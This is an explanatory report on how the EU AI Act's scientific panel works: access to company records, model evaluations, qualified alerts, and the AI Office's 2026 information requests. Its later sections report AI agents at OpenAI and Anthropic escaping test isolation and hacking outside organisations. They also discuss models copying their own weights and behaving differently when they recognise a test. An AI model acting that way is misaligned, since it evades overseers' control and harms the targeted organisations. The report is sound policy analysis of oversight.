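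The records go to the Commission first. Before the team can see them, the rapporteur must declare that the team will use them only for the stated purpose and describe how it will keep them confidential. If this information gives the AI Office reason to foresee a risk to data security or confidentiality, the Office can refuse access. Otherwise, it gives the rapporteur and the two contributors access through a secure channel for a limited time, which it can extend if the team gives a good reason.

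In this example, the records confirm the second training stage, and the team advises the AI Office that the presumption of systemic risk applies. The other 57 members, including most of those who authorised the request, cannot check this advice against the records. If the whole panel has to take a position, it must rely on the team's account. Restricting access reduces the risk of leaks, and companies would probably fight requests harder if 60 people could read the answers. But it also makes the Commission's choice of the three members very important.

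### What the procedure leaves to the AI Office

Under a literal reading of the regulation, a team of members can start investigating a model without anyone's permission but cannot ask for a company's documents until it has a rapporteur. Only a rapporteur can submit a request for assistance, and members cannot appoint one themselves. The Commission could hardly refuse every such appointment without undermining the members' right to choose their own subjects, but nothing requires it to appoint anyone quickly.

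The procedure adds to the Commission's own powers. When the Commission requests information for itself, it does so to check whether a provider complies with the Act. A request on the panel's behalf under Article 91(3) must instead be for information necessary for one of the panel's tasks, which include developing evaluation methods. A team designing a test for cyber capabilities could therefore seek details of how several companies run their own tests, even if nobody suspects any of them of breaking the rules.

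For questions about compliance, the AI Office can use a quicker route by adding the experts' questions to a request that the Commission is sending anyway. It did this in autumn 2026 with requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This route doesn't require a rapporteur, 20 authorisations or proof that the task would otherwise be impossible.

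However, contributing a question doesn't give the panel the right to read the answer. Article 17 of the Implementing Regulation covers only information that the Commission has demanded after a request for assistance. The AI Office may well want the experts' help in judging a company's answer, but the regulation doesn't guarantee that they will see it. Without seeing the answer, the experts can't tell whether the company evaded the question.

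### When members test a model themselves

Panel members can test a model for the Commission under Article 92 of the AI Act to find out what it does, since a company's documents show only what the company chose to record.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission normally has to find evaluators through a public call or a procurement procedure, and it can keep a standing list of candidates from such a call. However, it can appoint panel members as evaluators directly. That could save a lot of time when a new model looks dangerous, and the members have already been through one public selection. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

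The Commission's decision must specify what kind of access the provider has to give, by what technical means and by when. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, but the possibilities go far beyond typing questions into a chatbot. They include:

- a programming interface or the company's internal access;
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running.

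Evaluators can get the same access as the AI company's own employees, or more. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that the company can't grant access but make the model too slow to test properly. It can also require the company to switch off logging of the tests, because a company that could read the evaluators' prompts could adjust the model to do well on those particular tests.

Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. In the compute example, the company's records might be too incomplete to show whether it had followed the rules. The Commission could then order an evaluation and appoint one of the two contributors to help carry it out.

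That contributor would now have two jobs concerning the same model. Article 7(4) of the Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to assess whether the evaluation could affect the member's ability to do a current panel task independently, impartially and objectively. If it could, the member gives up the panel task and the Commission assigns it to somebody else. The evaluation takes priority, so a team could lose the member who knows the model best. The rule is still sensible, because someone who advised that a model is dangerous may be reluctant to report that the tests found little.

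Evaluators also go through a closer check of their independence than ordinary panel members do. The Commission must consider:

- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources;
- earlier evaluations for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

These criteria could apply to a member who has no personal contract with an AI company but runs an organisation that tests models for one. But they are factors for the Commission to weigh, and none automatically disqualifies anyone.

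The provider can object to an evaluator by sending the Commission reasoned observations. The Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the evaluator doesn't meet the Act's criteria. It may also end the appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the evaluator's independence, or if the evaluator fails to protect confidential information.

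An evaluator acts for the Commission, not the panel, and neither regulation gives the other members access to the model or the raw results. So one member could have studied a model's weights while the panel debates the same model using only public information.

### Requests from national authorities

The experts can also help the national authorities that check AI products. An authority might need them to enforce the Digital Omnibus's ban on AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a system whose maker never intended this use if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safety measures are inadequate. To apply that test to an image app, an authority needs somebody who can try to bypass the app's filters and judge whether better ones were available.

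The authority sends its request to the AI Office, explaining what help it wants and why the request is necessary and proportionate. The request must relate to market surveillance under the Act. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the full request to decide, as with a request for assistance, and must give reasons if it refuses. It also considers the panel's capacity and whether all member states have effective access to the experts. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

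Article 69 also requires the Commission to coordinate this help with the EU's testing support for AI, so that the experts and the testing facilities don't duplicate work. National authorities may call on the experts less than legislators expected, because the AI Office now supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. National authorities still supervise most products that one company builds on another company's model.

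### Hearings

If at least three members ask for a hearing, the chair can decline or have the secretariat organise one. The call for experts also made hearings subject to the secretariat's agreement. The panel can use a hearing to gather evidence from companies, academics, civil society groups or anyone else with a stake in the question.

Nobody has to attend a hearing or answer questions there, and the fines for misleading replies to a request for information don't apply. A hearing is therefore a poor way to get a company to reveal a secret. It is more useful for questions on which many people know a little, such as how fraudsters use voice-cloning tools or which safeguards have failed in practice. The panel also doesn't have to show that a hearing is necessary and proportionate, as it must for a request for assistance. The secretariat must publish the list of participants and the hearing's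 conclusions.

### Confidentiality and publication

Members may not reveal confidential information they obtain through their work for the panel. The EU treaties bind them to professional secrecy, and the Commission's security rules apply when they handle classified or sensitive material. All of them have signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. This limits academics on the panel, who can't base papers on a company's confidential records.

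A company that faces a fine can inspect the Commission's file on its case, but not the panel's correspondence and internal documents. Members can therefore argue frankly in their drafts about how dangerous a model is without expecting the company's lawyers to read them. The Commission can still disclose information it needs to prove an infringement.

Besides members' names, CVs and declarations, Article 12 of the Implementing Regulation requires the secretariat to publish the following on a Commission website "without undue delay":

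- the rules of procedure;
- opinions and recommendations;
- the participants and conclusions of hearings.

The secretariat can withhold an opinion if publishing it would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The last term is vague and could cover a lot. In the compute example, the public might learn that the panel considers the model a systemic risk but not how many operations its training took.

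The list doesn't include requests for assistance or the AI Office's replies. If the AI Office refused a request, the panel and the AI Board would know, but the public might not. No request has been published so far, but that is only weak evidence that the panel hasn't made one.

The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists no rules of procedure, opinions or hearings. The Commission's notice about the panel's meeting on 23 November doesn't mention any either. At that meeting, nearly six months after their appointment, members were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations and on four groups of risks, so they probably had no opinion to publish yet.

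The missing rules of procedure are harder to explain. The Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day, adopted its own rules on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The panel may have adopted rules that the secretariat hasn't posted, but Article 12 requires them to be published without undue delay.

These rules will settle practical matters that the Implementing Regulation leaves open, including how long a team has to finish a task and how members vote. They must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object before a deadline. If the panel used that method for requests for assistance, a rapporteur could count members who didn't reply towards the 20 authorisations needed. Getting 20 explicit replies from busy and mostly unpaid experts could take weeks.

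## What happens when the panel warns of a systemic risk?

If at least 31 of the 60 members suspect that a model is dangerous, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert. The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to use its enforcement powers. The Office may close the alert without acting, and it doesn't have to give reasons or tell the public. No alert was publicly known by early December 2026.

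### The two grounds

The European Commission's *Article 90* page gives the legal text. The panel may issue an alert if it "has reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model:

- poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level"; or
- meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk.

The panel needs only a suspicion to issue a warning on either ground. The standard has to be this low because the proof is often in company records that the panel can't see.

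To use the first ground, the panel must identify a specific model and a specific danger. A general worry, such as new models getting harder to monitor, doesn't qualify, though the panel could raise it in an ordinary opinion. When the European Commission advertised the posts in June 2025, it said the panel would alert the AI Office to "emerging risks", which sounds broader than Article 90 allows.

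The second ground for an alert concerns whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Act's preamble presents alerts as a way for the AI Office to learn of such models, in addition to its own monitoring. A company that undercounts its training compute may never notify the Commission that its model has passed the threshold. In November 2026, The Future Society and other organisations urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' compute declarations, according to Uuk.

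A slip in the article's wording could cause disputes. The alert must name a contact at the provider of the model "with systemic risk". Read literally, this would limit alerts to models already in that category and make the second ground nearly pointless, which the drafters probably didn't intend.

Euronews reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests, and these doubts could limit alerts more seriously. If the panel warned about a model a company had kept in-house, the company could argue that the Act doesn't cover it, and the AI Office might close the alert for that reason.

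### What an alert must contain

An alert must give the provider's contact point, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It must also include anything else the panel considers relevant, including information that members gathered on their own initiative. The panel doesn't have to show that an alert is necessary and proportionate, although it must show this for a request for assistance. An alert could be based entirely on published research or on members' own tests of a public model.

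Confidential evidence is harder to use, because members may use a company's documents only for the purpose stated in their request for assistance. If that purpose was to design a benchmark, they might not be allowed to cite the documents in an alert. They can instead state from the start that they are preparing an alert, since alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks. But at least 28 of the 31 votes needed would have to come from members who can't read the documents and must rely on the team's account of them.

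### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, and lets anyone download the weights. In January 2027, three panel members run it on their own computers. They find that it can break into patient-record software used by hospitals in a dozen EU countries with little human help.

The three panel members can start drafting an alert at once, because Article 7 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation lets members prepare alerts on their own initiative at any time, though without pay. The Commission doesn't have to appoint a rapporteur first, as it does for a request for assistance.

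An alert needs votes from a simple majority of the panel's members. Under the regulation, members who don't vote still count towards the total, so an alert with 29 votes in favour and 16 against would fail if all 60 seats were filled. The panel can add more detailed procedures in its own rules.

An earlier draft required a qualified majority for an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024). The institute, a non-profit that also publishes Uuk's newsletter, was responding to the Commission's consultation. It called the threshold unnecessarily high, because an alert doesn't automatically put a model in the systemic-risk category, and warned that the threshold could lead to deadlock. The final regulation requires only a simple majority.

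The Commission could arguably have set an even lower threshold for alerts. Article 68 of the Act, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), required it to set out how "the scientific panel and its members" issue alerts, which might suggest a role for individuals or small groups, but Article 90 gives the power to the panel. The regulation's preamble justifies the majority rule by citing the possible consequences for the provider.

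A warning from 31 experts is harder to dismiss than one from three, but the few members who specialise in a particular danger have to persuade many who know less about it. In the hospital example, a couple of dozen experts in law, ethics or robotics might have to judge a technical claim about hacking. A threshold of 20, as for requests for assistance, would have been defensible, since an alert by itself doesn't require a company to do anything.

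Suppose the panel approves the alert and sends it on 1 March through the secure interface that the AI Office must provide. The panel can also use this interface to correct, change or withdraw an alert. The regulation does not specify whether the panel needs a new vote to change or withdraw one.

The AI Office now has until 15 March to decide. On 12 March, it asks the members how they got past the model's safeguards, and they reply on 24 March. As with a request for assistance, the two weeks start when the AI Office receives the complete version, so the deadline moves to 7 April.

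The clause on further questions refers to "the requesting member", although the whole panel issues an alert, so it seems to come from the rules on requests for assistance. As a result, it is unclear who has to answer and whether other members must approve the answer. The AI Office could also delay a decision by asking the panel for facts that only the company has. Starting a measure and asking the company directly would make more sense, since the Commission, unlike the panel, can demand an answer.

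If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which cannot veto the decision. The Commission might request the company's own test results, or the AI Office might go on to evaluate the model.

At this point the panel gets a guaranteed role. The secretariat, after consulting the chair, must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. The secretariat could choose the three who found the problem and know it best, or three others who would look at it afresh. These advisers have no guaranteed right to read what the company sends, and neither do members who add questions to the Commission's own requests.

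If the AI Office decides against using its powers, it must close the alert. The regulation has no middle option, such as keeping the alert open while officials monitor the model.

In this example, three months pass between the first tests and the decision. By then, people may have downloaded thousands of copies of the model, and a recall cannot retrieve them. The regulation contains no emergency procedure, though the panel could speed up its part by voting within a day or two.

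### How an alert can lead to designation

The company in the example hasn't broken the notification rule, because its model is below the threshold. The duties for models with systemic risk don't yet apply to the company, but the Commission can make them apply by designating the model under Article 52.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert on the first ground, a concrete risk at EU level. Oddly, the article doesn't mention alerts on the second ground, which are about whether a model belongs in that category. The omission should make little difference, since the Commission can use the evidence from such an alert to designate the model on its own initiative.

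The Commission must base a designation on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include:

- the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model can work;
- the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
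- the number of registered end users.

An alert describes a particular danger, while these criteria mostly measure size, ability and reach, so the Commission has to show how the danger relates to the criteria. The hospital model is fairly small, and a model that anyone can download may have no registered users. The case for designating it would therefore depend mainly on evaluation results, which the panel's own tests could supply.

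Once the Commission designates a model, its provider must meet the extra duties in Article 55, such as risk mitigation and incident reporting, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. If the company in the example had released its model as open source, it would also have to start meeting the documentation rules.

Under Article 52(5), reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation no earlier than six months after it was made. The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. New safeguards might count as a new reason. If the provider thinks the Commission was wrong from the start, it has to go to court.

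Designation also fits awkwardly with the procedure for handling alerts. Article 19 of the Implementing Regulation requires the AI Office to close an alert unless it launches a measure under Articles 91 to 93, and designation isn't one of those measures. Under a literal reading, the AI Office would have to close an alert even if it led the Commission to designate the model. In practice, the Commission would probably request information from the company first, which would keep the alert open.

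### What the AI Office can decline to do

The AI Office has to evaluate every alert and decide on it in time. Any further action is optional, since under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers but doesn't have to. The AI Office could therefore close an alert even if it described a serious danger and all 60 experts had voted for it.

There are good reasons for some discretion. The AI Office may have confidential test results that answer the panel's concern, or know that the company has already fixed the problem. The experts could also be wrong. If every alert triggered an investigation, a majority of the panel could decide how the AI Office uses its staff.

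The lack of any duty to explain a dismissed warning is harder to defend. Officials have to justify refusing a request for assistance, but they can dismiss a panel majority's warning about a dangerous model without explanation. In practice, they would probably tell the panel something, if only because they need its cooperation.

An alert also adds very little to the Commission's powers, since the Commission can investigate and designate a model without hearing from the panel. Its main effect is to put the AI Office on notice. If the Office closed an alert about the hospital model and criminals later used that model to shut down hospitals, the officials responsible would face serious criticism for closing it. But that pressure depends on someone outside the AI Office and the panel knowing about the alert.

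### Whether the public would find out

The Implementing Regulation probably doesn't require anyone to publish an alert, because the publication list in Article 12 includes "opinions or recommendations" but doesn't name alerts.

The regulation treats qualified alerts as a separate instrument from opinions, with their own chapter and a secure channel. One could still argue that an alert is a kind of opinion, because it is a reasoned judgment and alerting is one of the tasks referred to in the article, which also requires the panel to work "in a transparent manner". Even if alerts did count as opinions, the exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests would apply.

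The drafting history also suggests that alerts will be kept secret. The Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to add alerts to the publication list, without details that would identify the model or its provider. It also wanted the AI Office to publish a summary of its decision on each alert. The final regulation includes neither proposal, although Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had significantly changed the draft on transparency.

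Members couldn't easily fill the gap themselves, because their duty of confidentiality might well cover the existence of an alert. A member who found a danger in a public model through independent research would be freer to publish the finding, though perhaps not to reveal that the panel had acted on it.

The public might still learn of an alert indirectly. If the panel held a hearing to gather evidence for an alert, the published conclusions might reveal it. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a newly designated model should appear on it, though the list need not mention the alert. A journalist could request the alert under the EU's law on access to documents, but the Commission could refuse in order to protect an investigation or a company's commercial interests.

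Some secrecy is justified. If the panel published its findings on the hospital model before the hospitals had fixed their software, it would be telling criminals where to find the flaws. An early announcement could also damage a company over a suspicion that turned out to be wrong. Leaving out the company's name wouldn't always help, because so few companies build the most capable models that readers could often guess which one the panel meant. The AI Office could avoid these problems by publishing only the number of alerts each year and how many it had closed. That would at least show whether it was ignoring the panel.

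### The plan to rely on alerts in 2025–26

The Commission originally planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models in the year between the start of providers' duties and the start of its own enforcement powers, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 23 July 2025 in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. The Commission believed that the AI Office could act on the alerts from August 2025, despite having few formal tools.

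According to Bertuzzi, the plan was also important for encouraging companies to adopt the voluntary Code of Practice. Presumably a company would be more willing to sign if it knew independent experts could report its models to the AI Office even before fines were possible.

But the panel didn't exist for the first ten months of the twelve-month enforcement gap, so nobody could have issued an alert. The call for experts was still open when Bertuzzi's article appeared, and it closed six weeks after the gap began. At the end of October, Zenner was still writing about whom the Commission should choose and expected the experts to start work in 2026. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026.

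The panel's alerts also had a weak legal basis before 2 August 2026, when Article 90 and the powers to demand information and test models started to apply. Article 52 had applied since August 2025, so the Commission could perhaps have designated a model in response to an alert. An alert could also have led to a conversation with the company, but not to a formal investigation, and the AI Office could not have forced the company to hand over documents or give access to its model.

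On 28 July 2026, days before the Commission's powers were due to begin, Stan reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An early warning system might have been useful in this kind of case, but the panel was less than two months old.

### No known alert by December 2026

The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, lists alerting the AI Office as one of the panel's core responsibilities but mentions no alert. The Commission's 25 November notice about the panel's latest meeting doesn't mention one either, and neither does the 24 November issue of Uuk's newsletter, which covers the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in some detail.

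The panel has probably never issued an alert, but this isn't certain, since nobody would have to announce one. In late November, the members were still deciding the scope of their first work, and an alert would have required 31 of them to agree on a case against a particular model.

The experts also had little reason to issue an alert about the best-known incidents, because the AI Office was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic and the panel had supplied some of the questions. An alert would be more useful for a model that the AI Office isn't investigating.

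## What did the AI Office ask AI companies in August 2026, and did the panel play a part?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and the Commission confirmed within days that they had gone to more than 30 companies. The requests covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency about training data. The Commission has not published a list of recipients, the deadline or any replies. No source shows that the scientific panel had a role in these requests.

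The exact date comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December 2026. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, and so has both inside knowledge and a professional interest. The AI Office's document was titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler thinks it was less simple than its title suggests.

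### What the Commission wanted to know

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said there were two strands, one on safety and security and one that "focuses more on copyright and transparency issues" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Most of what is known about the safety strand comes from an interview that Virkkunen gave to Euractiv. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, the Commission wanted to know:

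- how companies protect their models against theft, both online and in the buildings that house the hardware;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

Virkkunen said the first question was about preventing "humans or AI" from stealing a model. Theft by an AI would include a model copying its own weights to a computer outside the company's control, where the company could not switch the copy off.

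All four questions are about a company's practices, and the company can answer them from its own policies and records. None is about a particular model's capabilities, which the company might have to run new tests to determine.

On copyright, Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the required training-data summary or hadn't answered its informal questions. Euractiv had reported earlier that many providers had published only a sketchy version of the summary, or none at all.

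It isn't clear how many companies had to answer the safety questions. Euractiv says the requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright and treats the safety requests as separate. AFP's report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), says the questionnaires sent to the 30 or so companies were mostly about safety and copyright. The difference is probably explained by Mätzler's account that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The safety questions presumably went to a smaller group within the 30.

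### Which companies received a request

The Commission confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. According to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

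OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received formal requests, although both had admitted in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in very close dialogue with them. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reported in September that the requests had mainly gone to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether either had received a formal request.

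In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), based on an interview with the German news agency dpa, reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies and from several Chinese ones, but didn't say when. The Chinese companies could well have been among the August recipients in Asia.

Virkkunen later said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article. Those are nearly the same subjects as in August, so she may have been describing the August requests. However, Euronews linked the requests to the summer's hacking incidents and reported that the AI Office sent them after finding the companies'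 voluntary disclosures insufficient. That suggests OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs after August, but the Commission hasn't published the dates.

The way the Commission chose the recipients makes the list a poor guide to which models are dangerous. A company could get a formal request for ignoring an informal one, while a company with a riskier model could avoid a formal request by talking to the AI Office regularly.

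### How a formal request differs from a dialogue

In the year before August, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it asked providers about their risk management and suggested improvements. The European Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and says the AI Office will continue and may intensify them. The office may use its formal powers when dialogue isn't enough.

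In an informal dialogue, a company can decline to answer a question, or answer only the part that suits it, without risking a fine for it. Since 2 August, the AI Office "can compel" answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Mätzler found the office very cooperative before that date, and thinks it now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

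Under Article 91, a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline for replying and the possible fines. Stating the purpose also protects the company, which can object to questions unrelated to that purpose. The Act doesn't set a minimum or maximum period for replying. The August requests must have given a deadline, but it isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that has said nothing is late.

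The title "Simple request for information" seems to come from other EU laws. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the Commission can demand information either by simple request or by formal decision. It can fine a platform for a misleading answer to either, but it can fine a platform for not answering only if it used a decision.

The AI Act makes no such distinction. Article 91 obliges the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. But the Commission seems to be following the same two steps. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. A company that ignored the August request would probably have received a second one before being fined, though the Act doesn't require the Commission to send one.

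### What a company risks with a bad answer

A wrong answer can be worse for a company than a late one. For example, the Commission might ask a company which outside organisations tested its new model, for how long and with what access, and the company might reply that two organisations tested it before release.

If only one did, the answer is incorrect. If both did but the company leaves out that one of them had only three days, the answer is incomplete. If both tested an early version without the web access and coding tools of the final product, the answer could be misleading even though it is true.

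A fine requires intent or negligence, so an error that a careful company could not have avoided shouldn't lead to one. But a company can't shift the blame to its lawyers.

Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a misleading answer is the same as for breaking the substantive rules, so a company could in principle be fined as much for hiding a weak safeguard as for having one. This gives companies a strong reason to answer honestly, provided they think the Commission might find out. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, limits fines to 1% of turnover for misleading information and 6% for breaking its main rules.

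Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems. An employee who knows that their company's account of its security is false could use the whistleblower tool to tell the AI Office.

### What the Commission can do next

AFP's report in The Star calls the August requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The Commission can request information simply because it doesn't know whether a company complies, so a request isn't a finding of wrongdoing. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* also notes that the Commission hadn't disclosed any enforcement findings.

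The copyright part is closer to an accusation, because anyone can check whether a company has published its training summary. But a missing summary doesn't prove a breach, because providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

If the replies are satisfactory, the Commission can take no further action. If they aren't, it can ask for more or return to informal talks. It can also use its stronger powers, from testing the model to imposing fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. On 11 September, Regnier reminded companies that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", quoted by Cornelißen.

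A recall based on the August replies alone is very unlikely, since the Commission can't even request that a provider reduce a systemic risk without an evaluation. The replies can give the Commission grounds for one. But it could request that a company publish a missing summary without testing anything, so the copyright strand may well produce visible results first.

By early December, a little over three months after the AI Office sent its August requests, no replies were publicly known, and neither were any resulting evaluations, corrective measures or fines. The lack of public information doesn't mean much, because companies have good reasons not to publish what they told a regulator about their security, and the Commission may still be reading the answers.

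### No known role for the panel in August

The panel had existed for twelve weeks when the AI Office sent the requests. The press reports from August and September don't mention the panel, and in her comments to Euractiv, Virkkunen didn't say that the experts had helped with the questions.

The best evidence is the European Commission's notice of 25 November. It says the panel contributed questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss of control, after its special meeting on 9 October. It mentions no contribution in August. It also says that at the November meeting the AI Office "updated" members on its first enforcement actions, which sounds more like officials reporting on their own work than on work the panel had helped to prepare.

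The panel may still have had a small role. An official might have called one or two members for advice, and the AI Office would not have had to publish that. But a formal contribution by the panel as a whole seems unlikely, because the Commission would have had good reason to mention one in November, when it described what the panel had done.

The Commission also didn't legally need the panel for the August requests, because it was checking compliance on its own initiative. The experts wouldn't have been much help with the copyright questions, since the call for candidates didn't list copyright among the fields of expertise, but the safety questions match those fields closely.

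The AI Office could probably write a decent set of safety questions without the panel, because the Code of Practice already contains commitments on security, outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Four of the panel's experts had helped to lead the drafting of the code, so they may have influenced the August requests indirectly. But they worked on the code before the panel existed, so it doesn't count as the panel's work.

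### Where the experts could help

A general question lets a company answer vaguely. For example, any company can say that it gives outside evaluators adequate access. Someone who has tested models before release would ask how many days the testers had, whether they could switch off the safeguards, whether they saw the model's written reasoning, and whether the company could stop them from publishing the results. Those answers are much harder to embellish, and the AI Office can compare them across companies.

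This is the one kind of help that the Commission has publicly said it received, in the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Experts could probably contribute even more to judging the replies, because an answer can be accurate and still give a false impression of safety. Suppose a company reports that its monitoring catches 95% of attempts to use its model for hacking. Attackers can try again, and if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The attempts wouldn't actually be independent. Attackers learn from failure, which raises the chance, while a company may ban an account after a few suspicious requests, which lowers it. An expert would therefore ask what happens after the first detection, and who wrote the test prompts behind the 95%.

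The European Commission's notice says officials told panel members about priorities "which require scientific inputs from the panel". It doesn't list those priorities or mention asking the panel to judge any company's answers, though that might be one of them. To judge the answers, members would need to see them, and the rules don't guarantee that they can.

The questions about outside evaluators raise another difficulty for panel members who run testing organisations, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. He presumably knows better than most officials how much access testers get, but he would have a stake in the AI Office's conclusions on the subject.

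The AI Office needs to make a partly scientific judgement about whether a company's information is good enough or whether it has to test the model itself. Records can show how many employees are able to copy a model's weights, but they are much less useful for finding out whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. That requires experiments on the model, and panel members could advise on which ones would be worth the time.

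The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler, so the AI Office has a source of advice on this besides the panel. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel discussed its initial work in areas including evaluations. But the European Commission doesn't say whether that means developing test methods in general or advising on which companies' models to test. The members could propose advising on which models to test, since the AI Office invited them at that meeting to suggest topics for future work.

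## What did the panel do after the loss-of-control incidents of 2026?

After AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, the panel discussed the incidents with Henna Virkkunen at a special meeting on 9 October. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to the two companies. Both companies had replied by early December, when the Commission was still assessing their answers and hadn't announced a formal investigation. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it.

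### The incidents

An AI agent is a model set up to do tasks on its own, for example by running commands and using websites. Companies normally test an agent's abilities in an isolated environment so that its actions can't affect anyone outside, but in both cases the isolation failed.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that the hack took place between May and July, during a test OpenAI had started. In the other case, Anthropic said that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

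These incidents only partly meet the definition of "loss of control" in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, but people eventually halted the attack on Hugging Face.

Much of what the public knows about the two cases comes from the companies themselves, and there may be other cases. Bot Mutiny's list of incidents involving OpenAI's agents also includes one in which an agent got into an Australian Medicare portal.

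The Commission's public statements became sharper over the following weeks. In late August, Virkkunen warned about AI escaping human control, The Express Tribune reported in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", as quoted by Cornelißen. The special meeting took place four weeks later.

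### The special meeting on 9 October

The European Commission lists three subjects for the meeting: incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

The second and third subjects affect how likely further incidents are and how soon anyone would notice them. Developers monitor an agent by checking its actions and, often, its written reasoning. This monitoring becomes less useful if the written reasoning no longer reflects what the model is doing, or if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. An escape could then go on longer before anyone stops it.

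Recursive self-improvement could leave people less time to check each new model before a company uses it to build the next. Companies would also do more of their riskiest work with unreleased models, which the AI Act regulates least.

Virkkunen opened the meeting by telling the experts about the AI Office's first requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One of the three topics they covered was security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. She was probably describing the August requests, so the AI Office seems to have asked about containment before the panel contributed any questions.

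The experts' side of the discussion is known only from Euronews, whose report Bot Mutiny summarises. They raised three concerns:

- leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate;
- many incidents might therefore go unreported;
- more capable models tended to drift further from the goals their designers had set.

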